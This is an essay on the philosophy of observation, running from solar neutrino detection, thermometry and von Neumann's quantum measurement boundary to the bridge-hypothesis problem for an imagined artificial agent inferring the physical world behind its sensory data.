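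Shapere's conditions test whether a given candidate is observed, but they do not pick one event out of the chain. The counter also receives information without interference from the argon atoms inside it, so by the same conditions it directly observes argon. The core can still count as observed, but a complete physics of the detector would leave us with several observed things and several receptors.

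### Neutrinos that changed on the way

The gap between the measured and predicted rates lasted for more than thirty years. William Fowler, whose group had measured many of the nuclear reaction rates involved, suggested that the core might be temporarily producing less energy than usual. This would reduce the number of neutrinos reaching Earth within minutes but would not dim the sun's light for millions of years. Davis suspected that the solar model was wrong. In 2001 and 2002, the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada showed that both the model and the experiment had been right, because the total for all types of neutrino agreed with the prediction. The sun produces only the type that chlorine can capture, but many of these neutrinos change into other types before they arrive.

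This finding challenges the condition that nothing interferes. According to the explanation Davis favours, neutrinos change type as they pass through matter, starting with the sun's. If so, the condition, read strictly, was never met, and Davis did not directly observe the core. We could instead treat interference as a matter of degree. *Shapere on Observation* (online 2022) argues that Shapere's two examples are probabilistic while his conditions are absolute, and that only the amount of alteration to the information could plausibly separate neutrinos from light. Neutrinos would still meet the condition far better than light does, since physicists can calculate how many will have changed and correct for it. But the paper concludes that even the reworked conditions are not sufficient for direct observation.

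The episode also separates two conditions that Shapere wanted to keep together, freedom from interference and freedom from specific doubt. Until 2001, physicists could believe that nothing had interfered with the neutrinos, but they had an excellent reason to doubt the tank's output as a measure of the core, because it was off by a factor of three. Afterwards they knew that the neutrinos had changed, and the doubt was gone. The case for calling the observation direct therefore got weaker in 2001 if directness requires freedom from interference, but stronger if it requires freedom from specific doubt.

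Ahmed uses an older example to argue for a similar distinction. Light from the mountains of the moon reached Galileo's telescope without interference, so by Shapere's conditions he observed them directly. But his contemporaries doubted him because they did not share the assumptions he used to interpret the bright and dark patches. Ahmed adds that doubt comes in degrees, whereas "direct" and "indirect" do not, and concludes that scientists should judge each observation by the reliability of its method and its theories. This seems right about trust, but it leaves open which event is the observation.

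The Homestake result could still serve as a test even though it depended on theory. Kosso's *Observation* (1998) points out that the theories behind an observation may be independent of the theory it tests, which can keep the test from being circular. Davis used nuclear and neutrino physics to test a model of the sun. The sun's vibrations separately supported the model's temperatures, so physicists had reason to look for the fault elsewhere, and they eventually found it in the theory of neutrinos.

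### Where the receptor stops

Ahmed reads Shapere as saying that the observation is complete once the receptor has captured the neutrino. But the capture left one atom of argon among an enormous number of other molecules, where it might sit for weeks before anyone extracted it. If the capture is enough, then an observation also occurs whenever a chlorine nucleus in the sea absorbs a neutrino. Ahmed therefore says that an observation requires a person who understands what the raw data mean, even if no person perceives them directly.

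He considers the objection that an artificial intelligence might capture the signal, analyse it and write the report. He admits it would be hard to deny that such a machine had made an observation. But he worries that its methods might be too opaque for anyone to check, and he finds it unclear whether it would be a tool or an observer. He is inclined to think that an observer would have to be conscious or at least have something like curiosity. His argument doesn't support so strong a requirement. The chlorine in the sea lacks any process that uses the capture to revise a belief or choose an action, and a program could supply that process without being curious.

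The outer edge of the instrument is just as hard to locate. In 1975, Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor announced that they had discovered a pulsar in close orbit with another star. The pulsar's radio signals later showed that the pair was losing energy as it would if it were emitting gravitational waves. In 2016, the LIGO and Virgo collaborations announced the first "direct" detection of such waves, made with laser instruments on Earth. Jamee Elder, whose account of the two cases Ahmed discusses, considers describing the pair of stars as part of the detector. The waves then act on the detector in both cases, and there no longer seems to be a difference between direct and indirect detection. She answers that scientists can intervene on LIGO to test and calibrate it, as Davis could with his 500 atoms, but they cannot intervene on the stars.

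Ahmed describes a case that is awkward for a criterion based on intervention. Some scientists propose to photograph planets of other stars by using the sun as a lens, since its gravity bends light, and placing a telescope at least 650 times as far from the sun as the Earth is. If the sun is part of the detector, the detector has a part that nobody can adjust. If it is not, the images are indirect, although the scientists call their method direct imaging. Ahmed raises this dilemma against Shapere, who also relied on scientists' control over the receptor, but it applies to Elder's criterion too. A defender could reply that control comes in degrees and that one can test a lens without moving it, by looking at something familiar. Galileo tested his telescope on objects on Earth. But then the instrument's boundary depends on what people can check, and it will shift as they learn to check more.

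*Theory and Observation in Science* recommends that philosophers worry less about the word "observation" and instead talk about data and what questions the data can be used to answer. For example, scientists who study the brain by magnetic resonance apply pulses, record radio signals, estimate the oxygen in the blood and colour in a picture. The entry holds that asking whether they observe brain activity is uninformative. The advice is sensible for a working scientist, but it helps less with an agent that has to model itself, because the agent still needs to know which physical event constitutes its data.

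### Van Fraassen's unaided observer

Bas van Fraassen draws the line much more narrowly, counting only perception without instruments as observation. *The Scientific Image* (1980) argues that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning roughly that what they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory doesn't require believing what it says about unobservable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* gives his rough guide: a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it if it were present to us. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could see them from nearby. A cell is not, because no one can see it unaided from any position, and a person at a microscope sees only an image. Van Fraassen would say that Davis detected neutrinos but observed only a record of pulses.

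Many philosophers find van Fraassen's line arbitrary. Paul Churchland objected that a planet in a remote galaxy is out of reach because of its distance and an electron because of its size, and that we have to go beyond the evidence in the same way to learn about either. The unaided senses are also not especially reliable. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes from particles and reported them for elements where Ernest Rutherford's laboratory found none. James Chadwick visited and secretly altered the equipment so that in some trials no particles could reach the screen, but the assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate. They failed the test that Davis passed with his argon atoms. Van Fraassen can reply that his line concerns how much a person must believe to accept a theory, and that he never claimed the eye was infallible.

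Van Fraassen also agrees that philosophers cannot determine by reflection what is observable. Human beings are physical systems, so what they can perceive is a question for physics and physiology. This invites a charge of circularity, because the theories that describe the eye refer to photons and molecules, which nobody can see. We need to know what is observable to decide how much of these theories to believe, but we rely on the theories to know what is observable. Alan Musgrave and three other critics argued that van Fraassen cannot coherently distinguish the observable from the unobservable within his own philosophy. For example, the claim that electrons are unobservable is itself a claim about electrons, so his principles seem to give him no reason to believe it. *Can a Constructive Empiricist Adopt the Concept of Observability?* (online 2022) reports that van Fraassen answered only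 Musgrave, who said he could not understand the answer, and argues that the answer was not enough.

The circularity affects our knowledge of the line between observable and unobservable more than the line itself. What people can see is a fact about people, and would be even if nobody had a theory of vision. But what is observable to us depends on who "we" are. Van Fraassen means the community whose science is in question, and Finnur Dellsén's *Expanding the Empirical Realm* (2024) notes that a thing could stop being observable to a community without any real change in the thing. Similarly, which sentences Quine counted as observation sentences depended on how widely the community was drawn. For a robot whose camera can be unscrewed and replaced, it isn't clear what "unaided" observation would mean.

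In *A Case for Old-Fashioned Observability, and a Reconstructed Constructive Empiricism*, Chang (2004) still ties observation to the senses, but more loosely. He applies "observable" to qualities instead of objects. A quality is observable if human sensation can register it, with or without instruments, and without any interpretation the observer could have declined to make. This definition avoids the need to trace information from an object to a receptor. It also raises the question of how people come to read a quality such as warmth off a scale when at first they could only feel it.

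### Which fluid follows temperature?

Touch is an unreliable guide to temperature, as Kemp's example of the two hands showed. Ahmed reports Chang's account that people first trusted thermoscopes, instruments that respond to heat but have no numerical scale, because the instruments mostly agreed with touch, and later trusted them enough to use them to correct it.

Putting numbers on the scale is harder. Chang discusses the difficulty in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* lay it out in steps. We want to know a quantity X that we cannot observe directly, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can observe, by means of a law X = f(Y). For a mercury thermometer, X is temperature and Y is the height of the column. To discover f by experiment, we would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but we have no values of X until we know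 f. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, and it is a form of what philosophers call the coordination problem. The function f is in effect a bridge rule read backwards, from the datum to the physical state. (John von Neumann would later use a thermometer to ask where the measured system ends and the observer begins.)

Suppose an instrument maker fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each at 0 in melting ice and at 100 in boiling water, and divides the space between the marks evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. If the divisions are supposed to show equal steps of temperature, at most one of the thermometers can be right.

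Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. He assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, so equal amounts at the freezing and boiling points should mix to a temperature exactly halfway between them, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer showed 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and he concluded that nature had intended mercury for thermometers. John Dalton rejected De Luc's assumption and thought that the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that they must be cooler. To find out who was right, they would have needed a thermometer that they already trusted.

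### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, avoided theories of heat as far as he could. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which he called comparability. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, two thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same conditions. A type that lacks comparability therefore cannot be right, and an experimenter can discover this without knowing the true temperature.

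Regnault varied the glass of mercury thermometers. At 250 degrees on the air thermometer, four kinds of glass gave readings from 250.05 to 253.00. At 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.50 and one made of ordinary glass read 354.00. He then varied the density of the air in air thermometers, which show temperature by the pressure of the enclosed air. In the hottest comparison, one instrument had a pressure of 1,697 millimetres of mercury and the other 1,297, but they read 339.68 and 339.39 degrees. Regnault decided to use only the air thermometer above 100 degrees.

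Regnault's apparatus used a mercury thermometer to measure the air temperature in some thin connecting tubes, so he seems to have relied on the instrument he was rejecting. Chang defends him by arguing that the tubes held too little air for an error there to make much difference, and that mercury was reliable enough at the moderate temperatures involved. More importantly, the test was whether the final readings agreed, so Regnault did not have to justify each step that led to them.

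The test needs one assumption, which Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. He thinks neither logic nor experience can prove this, but that we would not accept anything that violated it as real. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) accordingly describes comparability as a minimal condition for treating something as measurable, and notes that Chang does not credit Regnault with permanently escaping circularity.

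Regnault's results count strongly against mercury as a general standard at high temperatures, but he still had to decide what counted as a type of thermometer. Someone could treat mercury in Choisy crystal as a separate type, and thermometers of that type might agree well enough. Two types could also pass the test but disagree with each other, or every type could fail, and the test provided no rule for either case.

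Comparability does not determine f either. Suppose we replace every reading t with t²/100. The fixed points stay at 0 and 100, but 50 becomes 25. Two air thermometers that agreed exactly before will still agree exactly, and air thermometers will still agree much better than mercury ones. Regnault's comparisons therefore cannot show that equal steps on his scale are equal steps of temperature. Agreement between different types of instrument does not show this either. According to the NYU notes, Claude Pouillet found in 1837 that, below the freezing point of water, the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and the current from a heated junction of two metals all seemed to be proportional to one another. This is good evidence that the instruments respond to something in common, but they would agree just as well if we squared all three readings in the same way.

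The theory of heat later gave a reason to prefer Regnault's scale. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* recounts that William Thomson's work in thermodynamics supplied an absolute definition of temperature, and that his experiments with James Joule showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with it in practice. A physicist who used the squared scale would still predict every reading correctly, but the laws of heat would be more complicated to write down.

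## Quantum measurement: von Neumann's movable boundary between observer and observed

The mathematician John von Neumann also used a thermometer as an example, but to ask where the observer begins rather than whether the reading is correct. Anyone who applies quantum mechanics has to divide the world into an observed system and an observer. In his 1932 treatise on the theory's mathematical foundations, von Neumann argued that this division may fall at the thermometer, at the eye or deep in the brain without changing the predicted results.

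### Two rules for one world

A quantum state assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement, and the square of the amplitude is the probability of that result. (Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but the ones below are ordinary positive numbers.) Von Neumann's theory has two rules for how the state changes. While nothing measures the system, its state follows Schrödinger's wave equation, which is deterministic and reversible. When something measures it, the state jumps randomly and irreversibly to one that matches the result. Physicists now call this jump collapse.

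The wave equation and the collapse rule give conflicting descriptions of a measurement. A measuring instrument is made of atoms, so the wave equation ought to cover its interaction with the system, but the equation never produces a collapse. Von Neumann therefore applies the wave equation within the observed part of the world and the collapse rule where that part interacts with the observing part. Anyone using the theory in this form has to decide which part is which.

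Von Neumann considered whether the randomness might only reflect ignorance of the observer's physical state before the measurement. He rejected this because the probabilities would then depend on the observer alone. An observer whose hidden state produced a certain result 36 per cent of the time would get it 36 per cent of the time from every system, but in quantum mechanics the probabilities depend on how the system was prepared.

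### From the mercury to the brain

Information Philosopher's *Von Neumann Measurement* quotes von Neumann's temperature example. A physicist can calculate the temperature around the bulb and then say that the thermometer measures it, which makes the thermometer part of the observer. The physicist can also calculate how far the mercury expands and say that the observer sees the length of the column. A longer calculation follows the light from the column through the lens of the eye to an image on the retina. With enough knowledge of physiology, the calculation could continue along the optic nerve to chemical changes in the brain, so that the eyes belong to the observed system and the observer perceives those changes.

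According to von Neumann, the calculation has to stop somewhere, because we learn from experience only that an observer has made a certain observation, never that a physical quantity has a certain value. But he thought the stopping place was arbitrary "to a very large extent". He connected this freedom with a principle of psycho-physical parallelism, which requires every part of a subjective perception to have corresponding physical processes. *Observable and Unobservable in Quantum Mechanics* (2025) notes that a physicist who stops at the retina, or earlier, can leave the workings of consciousness out of the theory.

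*Between Myth and History* (Laudisa, 2025) compares von Neumann's treatise with David Bohm's 1951 textbook. Bohm also let the boundary between observer and observed move, but with a different limit, requiring only that it fall at a stage that classical physics describes well. In his example of a photograph, the observer may be someone looking at the photographic plate, may include the plate and the camera, or may begin behind the retina. *Duality and measurement* (2026) distinguishes two boundaries that physicists usually treat as one. The boundary described by Niels Bohr's Copenhagen school is physical and belongs to the apparatus, while von Neumann's is logical and belongs to the observer.

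### One photon and three boundaries

The polarisation of a photon, which is the direction in which its electric field oscillates, provides a simple case. Suppose someone prepares a photon in the state

0.6 |H⟩ + 0.8 |V⟩,

where |H⟩ stands for horizontal polarisation and |V⟩ for vertical. A measurement gives H with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and V with probability 0.8² = 0.64.

Now add an apparatus whose pointer swings left for a horizontal photon and right for a vertical one. The wave equation is linear, so whatever it does to two states separately it also does to their sum. The interaction therefore changes

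(0.6 |H⟩ + 0.8 |V⟩) |ready⟩

into

0.6 |H⟩ |left⟩ + 0.8 |V⟩ |right⟩.

Then an observer looks at the pointer. If we treat the observer as one more physical system, the state becomes

0.6 |H⟩ |left⟩ |sees left⟩ + 0.8 |V⟩ |right⟩ |sees right⟩.

If the boundary lies between the photon and the apparatus, the photon collapses to H with probability 0.36 or to V with probability 0.64, and the pointer and the observer then take the corresponding states. If the boundary lies between the apparatus and the observer, the photon and the pointer collapse together, to H and left with probability 0.36 or to V and right with probability 0.64. No term combines H with right or V with left, so the pointer's position always matches the photon's polarisation. If the boundary is somewhere in the observer's brain, collapse applies to the last expression, and the probabilities are still 0.36 and 0.64, because each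 interaction correlates one more object with the photon's polarisation without changing the amplitudes.

Von Neumann showed that the wave equation permits such an interaction for any list of results. In his construction, the pointer moves m places along its scale when the system is in state number m. He did not show that real instruments work this way, though he remarked that quantum mechanics would contradict experience unless they did, at least approximately.

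Laudisa takes the proof to mean that the boundary is a convention. If the statistics had depended on its position, physicists would have had to find out where it was. He also uses the proof to argue against the common story that von Neumann believed consciousness causes collapse. If something physical collapsed at the boundary, its position could hardly be arbitrary. Von Neumann discussed consciousness on only about four pages, and Laudisa finds no claim there that it affects the state. On this reading, von Neumann was agnostic about how collapse happens.

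The calculation also explains why physicists could work successfully for decades without agreeing on what an observation is. They expect H in 36 per cent of cases whether they place the observation at the pointer or at the retina.

### Wigner's friend

Von Neumann's proof covers only results about the original system, in this case the photon. If someone measures the photon and the apparatus together, or both of them and the observer, the prediction can depend on where the boundary is.

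Optical equipment can already show this for a single photon. Information Philosopher describes a crystal that sends horizontal and vertical photons along separate paths, followed by an inverted crystal that reunites the paths. With no detector in between, the photon comes out in its original state. Suppose it then meets a filter for light polarised at 45 degrees, halfway between H and V. It passes with probability

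½ (0.6 + 0.8)² = 0.98.

If the photon had collapsed at the first crystal, it would have arrived as either H or V and passed with probability 0.5 in both cases. The difference of 0.48 is due to interference, because the theory adds the two amplitudes before squaring them. A physicist who placed the boundary at the first crystal would therefore predict the wrong probability, even though that crystal had separated H from V.

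In a 1961 essay, the physicist Eugene Wigner replaced the apparatus with a person. A friend measures the photon in a closed laboratory while Wigner waits outside. If the friend counts as the observer, collapse occurs when the friend looks at the pointer. If only Wigner counts, the whole laboratory, including the friend, remains in the sum of two states until he opens the door. When he asks what the friend saw, the probability of "left" is 0.36 under both accounts.

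But suppose Wigner could test whether the laboratory is in the equal sum of its two states, as the filter does for the photon. He would get a positive result with probability 0.98 if no collapse had occurred and 0.5 if the friend had already collapsed the state. He would need to control practically every particle in the room, and no one can do anything like that to a human being. Still, the wave equation does not rule the test out, so the boundary is a free choice only as long as nobody can perform an interference test on what lies inside it.

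Laussy points out in *Wigner61a* that Wigner did not think the friend could be in such a sum. Wigner suggested that the friend's consciousness prevents this, a view he later gave up. Researchers have since extended the thought experiment to observers who reason about one another's results. Hausmann and Renner (2025) report in *The firewall paradox is Wigner's friend paradox* that in one such extension, quantum theory conflicts with a rule for combining two observers' perspectives. If they are right, we cannot always put Wigner's observations and his friend's into a single list of what happened.

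### Bell's shifty split

John Bell objected to having a movable boundary in a basic theory. *John Stuart Bell* (2014), a memoir by a colleague, recalls that the theory's two rules for how a quantum state changes had worried him since university. In *Against 'measurement'*, Bell (1990) grants that ordinary quantum mechanics is fine for all practical purposes, but he wanted an exact theory, stated completely in mathematics and leaving nothing to the physicist's discretion.

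Bell thought that "measurement" had no place in the axioms of quantum mechanics and asked what qualifies a physical system as a measurer. Did the wave function of the world first collapse when single-celled life appeared, after thousands of millions of years, or only later, when there were trained scientists? If simpler processes also count as measurements, then collapse must be happening more or less everywhere, all the time.

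Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz had tried to answer this in their textbook without mentioning people. They defined an apparatus as an object that obeys classical mechanics accurately enough, and a measurement as any interaction between it and a quantum object. Bell replied that this doesn't settle which objects are classical enough or exactly when collapse occurs. Because a collapse in this theory either happens or doesn't, the definition would need a cutoff for how accurate is enough.

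Bell accepted that physicists can move what he called the "shifty split". They can count the apparatus as part of an enlarged quantum system, apply the measurement rules at that system's boundary and check that the predictions agree. But a split remains, and no position for it is perfectly safe. Even a division between the particle counters and the computer cuts through atoms in the wires.

The strength of the objection depends on what the theory is for. If it is meant to describe a world that existed long before physicists, it can hardly depend on where a physicist chooses to stop calculating. If it is a tool for predicting what its user will experience, the user may leave themselves out of the description. QBism takes the second view and treats a quantum state as an agent's personal degrees of belief. *"B" is for Bohr* (2019) presents a QBist answer to Bell in which each user has their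 own split between the world and their experience, and none of these splits is vague. But two other QBists, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, regard the measuring device as an extension of the agent, like a prosthetic hand. So people who agree that the split belongs to the agent can still disagree about where the agent ends, much as they might about Bohr's stick.

### What decoherence selects

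The theory of decoherence explains why nobody sees interference between a pointer on the left and a pointer on the right. Light and air molecules constantly strike the pointer, and how they scatter depends on its position. The surroundings therefore enter the state too:

0.6 |H⟩ |left⟩ |E₁⟩ + 0.8 |V⟩ |right⟩ |E₂⟩.

Here E₁ and E₂ are the states of the surroundings that go with each pointer position. Someone who performs the interference test on the photon and the pointer alone now gets a positive result with probability 0.5 + 0.48c, where c measures how much E₁ and E₂ overlap, from 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable to 1 if they are identical. Suppose, for illustration, that each particle of light that scatters off the pointer multiplies c by 0.9. After 100 of them, c is about 0.00003 and the probability is about 0.50001, which is practically what collapse predicts.

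Decoherence favours quantities that are stable and widely recorded. The surroundings respond to the pointer's position, so a pointer in one place stays in a definite state, whereas a sum of two distant positions almost immediately loses its interference. The scattered light also carries many copies of the information about position, so several people can each catch a little of it and agree that the pointer is on the left without disturbing the pointer. Decoherence therefore gives a physical reason to count the pointer's position, but not the photon's path between the two crystals, as a possible observation.

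But this leaves far too many records. The result "left" is recorded in the pointer, in light that strikes the wall, in light that leaves through the window, on the observer's retina and in the observer's brain. Decoherence explains why these records agree and last, but most of them are not anyone's observation. To identify the one that is, we would need to know which physical system uses a record to update its beliefs or choose its actions, and the equations of decoherence don't include this. *Is quantum decoherence reality or appearance?* develops an account of decoherence but still treats the cut between object and subject as a subjective choice that can be shifted.

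Bell had a further objection to arguments of this kind. Kurt Gottfried's textbook drops the interference terms for large objects, on the grounds that no one will ever detect the error, and then interprets the remaining numbers as probabilities. Bell agreed that the interference is undetectable in practice, but he was puzzled by the step from "left and right" to "left or right", because removing the interference still leaves both terms in the state. Von Neumann had first assumed that the state jumps to one result and then derived the loss of interference. Bell argued that the reverse argument needs an extra assumption. The calculation above supports this, since both terms remain when c reaches zero.

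### Removing the boundary from the physics

Some theories supply the missing step by changing the physics. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber altered the wave equation so that every particle occasionally localises at random, whether or not anyone is watching. For a single particle this is too rare to notice. A pointer has so many particles that one of them localises almost at once, which brings the whole pointer to one side. The theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm keeps the wave equation but gives every particle a definite position, so the pointer is always in one place. Bell thought both theories might lead to an exact theory without a split, though he wasn't sure that either could be made consistent with relativity.

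*The role of the observer in the Everett interpretation* (2012) notes the common claim that an observer is not an essential part of such theories. This answers Bell, but it also means that their laws don't identify anyone's observations. The pointer and the particles in the retina and the brain all have definite positions.

Many-worlds theories, which go back to Hugh Everett's work in the 1950s, keep the wave equation and drop collapse. Both terms of the sum are real, so one version of the observer sees left and another sees right. Because both results occur, the probabilities 0.36 and 0.64 need a new interpretation. Each version of the observer has a memory that matches one position of the pointer. It is natural to call that memory the observation, although in the wave equation that memory is just another physical record, like the pointer or the light on the wall.

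## Cai: a program that must guess what its colours stand for

In a complete physical description, an observer's memory is one record among many. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* starts instead with an agent that already has its data and must work out what kind of physical world produced them. Bensinger wrote the essay from the notes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the risks of advanced AI, who had set out the problem on Facebook and answered questions about it.

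The agent is an imaginary program called Cai. It has received four blocks of colours, where C stands for cyan, Y for yellow and M for magenta:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai has to predict the next block. It starts from the assumption that it lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change from one moment to the next according to fixed local laws. The grid has three rows of three tiles, each tile is white, black or grey, and Cai is the black tile in the centre. Tiles have no diagonal effects, so Cai can sense only the four tiles that share an edge with it. It guesses that each block reports on these tiles in the order south, west, north, east. (Cai "guesses" and "believes" only in the sense that it weighs predictions and selects actions as if it held the belief.)

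Under Hypothesis A, black tiles appear as cyan, white tiles as yellow and grey tiles as magenta. The bridge rule is just this mapping, but the physics is complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey one on the opposite side turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, but stays black if it touches a third white tile.

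Hypothesis B keeps the exchange law and drops the others. Its bridge rule matches A's, except that a grey tile to the north appears as cyan, as if it were black.

Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours. The bottom row and Cai's own tile stay black, so only five tiles change. The table, worked out by hand from the two sets of laws, lists their colours in the order west, north-west, north, north-east, east, with w for white, g for grey and b for black.

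| Block | Tiles under A | Tiles under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1: CYYM | w w w w g | w w w w g |
| 2: CYYY | w w w g w | w w w g w |
| 3: CYCM | w w b w g | w w g w g |
| 4: CYYY | w w w g w | w g w g w |
| 5: not yet seen | w w b w g (CYCM) | g w g w g (CMCM) |

The grey tile starts in the east and moves to the north-eastern corner, where Cai can't sense it. A and B give different explanations for the cyan that Cai receives from the north in the third block. Under A, the north tile has turned black, which stops the grey from spreading. Under B, the north tile is grey but looks black, so the grey continues round the other corner and reaches the west in the fifth block. A grey tile between two white ones turns both of them grey, so the number of grey tiles can grow. From then on, A's predictions alternate between CYCM and CYYY, and B's alternate between CMCM and CYYY, so they differ in one colour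 out of every eight.

### What a bit of bridge should cost

A has a simpler bridge than B but more complex physics, so we compare their total description lengths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the exchange law takes 8 bits, A's other laws take 10, the plain colour code takes 5 and the exception for the north takes 8. The starting grid is the same under both hypotheses, so its description length cancels out. A then takes 23 bits (18 for the physics and 5 for the bridge), and B takes 21 (8 for the physics and 13 for the bridge). Because B is 2 bits shorter, a simplicity prior makes it four times as probable as A. If these are the only candidates, Cai should give a probability of 0.8 to magenta from the west in the next block.

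But a bit of bridge may need a different weight from a bit of physics. If each bridge bit counts as w bits, A's total is 18 + 5w bits and B's is 8 + 13w. The totals are equal at w = 1.25. At w = 1.5, A's is 25.5 and B's is 27.5, which makes A four times as probable and lowers the probability of magenta to 0.2. Cai can't use the sixteen colours to choose w, since both hypotheses fit them perfectly.

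In this case the next block will decide between the two. More data won't always help, though. Suppose the block is CYCM, which rules out B. Cai could patch B with a second exception, under which a grey tile to the west appears as yellow. The patched hypothesis predicts the same colours as A forever. If the patch takes another 8 bits, the patched hypothesis has a total of 8 + 21w, against 18 + 5w for A. At w = 1, A is 64 times as probable, but at w = 0.5 the patched hypothesis is four times as probable as A, and no further colours will change these ratios. Yet under one hypothesis the west tile keeps turning grey, and under the other it is always white. This difference matters for a program that has to keep the west tile white, though not for one that only has to predict colours.

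In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger calls it risky to draw a permanent line between two categories of hypothesis and warns that designers may wrongly penalise one of them. One could try to avoid choosing w by writing physics and bridge as one program and counting all its bits equally. This sets w to 1, which is a reasonable default, but the choice of programming language can still reverse the ranking, as it could for the blinking lamp.

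### An apricot, and a world of coloured patches

If Cai didn't penalise bridges for complexity, it could explain any data. Bensinger imagines a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. For Cai, one atom would stand for the first cyan, another for the yellow after it, and so on through the whole record. The physics can be very simple because the apricot doesn't have to do anything, and the bridge is just a list of the data. That list doesn't help Cai predict the next block, because Cai could fit any of the 81 possible blocks by assigning four more atoms.

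Counting the bits needed to describe the bridge eventually rules the apricot out, though the apricot does fairly well on so little data. A list of colours drawn from three takes about 1.6 bits per entry, so Cai's sixteen colours take about 25 bits. On the invented figures, A takes 23 bits, plus about 13 for the initial shades of the eight tiles around Cai, which makes about 36. The list is therefore shorter so far, leaving aside the bits needed to describe the apricot itself. After ten blocks, the list takes 63 bits and A still takes 36.

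The opposite mistake is to demand too much simplicity from the bridge. The simplest bridge says that a thing exists if and only if the agent experiences it. A very heavy penalty on complex bridges would push Cai towards this rule, and Cai would conclude that the world consists of coloured patches that come into being four at a time. Such a world has no corners where the grey tile could be between the first block and the third, so its laws would have to make magenta vanish from the east and return without involving hidden tiles.

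Bensinger says that the trade-off is real and that any artificial agent needs some way of making it, but he does not specify a penalty that avoids both mistakes.

### Why the colours need translating

Cai's laws are about tiles and its data are colours, so it faces the type error between physical hypotheses and data. A law about black tiles implies nothing about how probable cyan is until something connects black tiles with cyan.

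Bensinger argues that describing the tiles as cyan, yellow and magenta from the start would not remove the mismatch, because the cyan that Cai perceives and the cyan that it attributes to a tile are different things even if they share a name. Under Hypothesis B, for example, the northern tile would be magenta in the new vocabulary but look cyan, which Cai could hardly express if it had only one notion of colour.

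It wouldn't help much if the data looked like basic physical facts, such as the exact positions of particles. A rational agent could never be certain that these facts were basic, so it would still have to consider hypotheses about smaller particles and how they give rise to the data.

I think the argument shows that translation must happen somewhere between hypothesis and data, but it does not show that the translation has to be a separate part of the hypothesis with its own complexity penalty.

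### From the neighbouring tile to the transistor

So far the bridges have linked Cai's colours to tiles outside it. Cai models itself as a black tile with no internal structure, although its computations are complex. Bensinger concludes that either the computations happen outside the grid, as if someone had plugged Cai into a simulation, or the world is more complicated than Cai thinks, perhaps because the tiles are made of smaller things. In either case, some physical process carries out the computations. Cai also needs hypotheses about this process to predict its own behaviour reliably.

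Humans were once in the same position. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood. People later examined brain tissue under microscopes, found a fine mesh of cells, and concluded that they had been thinking with it. They relied on their eyes and on what they already knew about microscopes, so they used some bridges to discover others.

A bridge to the agent's own hardware can equate seeing cyan with a certain hardware state, rather than treat that state as the cause. Other bridges link a decision to the behaviour that follows it. A bridge can also connect two senses, as in Bensinger's example of seeing yellow whenever one tastes isoamyl acetate, which smells of bananas.

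The data may also be introspective, as when Bensinger imagines an AI that senses its own memory use. He suggests that a person who longs for children could infer from this longing alone that they might have an evolved mind and live in a universe with a history of evolution. Scientists tend to distrust introspection because people are bad at it, but an AI might be much better at monitoring itself than at seeing. For Bensinger, an internal state can serve as data if it correlates with something in the world.

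The shift to hardware also changes the bit counts. In Hypothesis B, the exception for the north is part of the bridge. Suppose Cai now models its own body in detail and finds a faulty sensor on its northern side. The fault is a physical fact, so the bits that describe it count as physics, and the bridge can map a state downstream of the sensor to the colour cyan without any exception. This makes little difference if bridge bits and physics bits are weighted equally. If they are weighted differently, the ranking of the hypotheses can depend on whether the bridge attaches to something distal, such as a tile, or something proximal, such as a voltage. This is awkward, since both descriptions may be of the same world.

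Bensinger presents this as an open problem and offers no algorithm for finding the hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, announced a later attempt to solve it by MIRI's Nate Soares in *New report* (2015). Soares discusses ways to formalise a kind of induction in which an agent uses its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent.

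An agent looking for its hardware could also pick the wrong object. A commenter on Bensinger's essay borrows an example from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), in which an elaborate code maps the states of a rock to the steps of a computation. An agent with a strange enough prior might therefore conclude that it is the rock. The commenter replies that a code made to fit past data will fail on the next few data, so an agent that learns in the ordinary way must keep extending the code or give up the idea. The commenter then proposes a criterion: a physical thing runs an agent's program if the agent, reasoning by induction, would eventually arrive at the correct bridge between itself and that thing. This criterion presupposes a correct bridge, so it can't define one. But the argument about failed predictions is sound, and it rules out the rock in the same way as the apricot.

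### Fixing the bridge in advance

A designer who knows how a robot's camera works might build in the bridge rule as a certainty, which Bensinger calls a bridge axiom. He objects that designers are not certain how an AI's perceptual states arise from physics, or even that their physics is correct. He argues that making the AI unable to doubt the rule would not justify its certainty, and that pretending to know more than they do would not protect designers from the consequences of being wrong.

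Suppose B is true, but a designer has given Cai the plain colour code as an axiom. When CMCM arrives, Cai can't consider that its view of the north might be misleading. It has to conclude that the north tile is black and then find laws under which a black tile there spreads grey to its neighbours, as a grey tile would. It may find such laws and predict its colours correctly, but its beliefs about the north tile will be wrong, and no amount of data can correct them.

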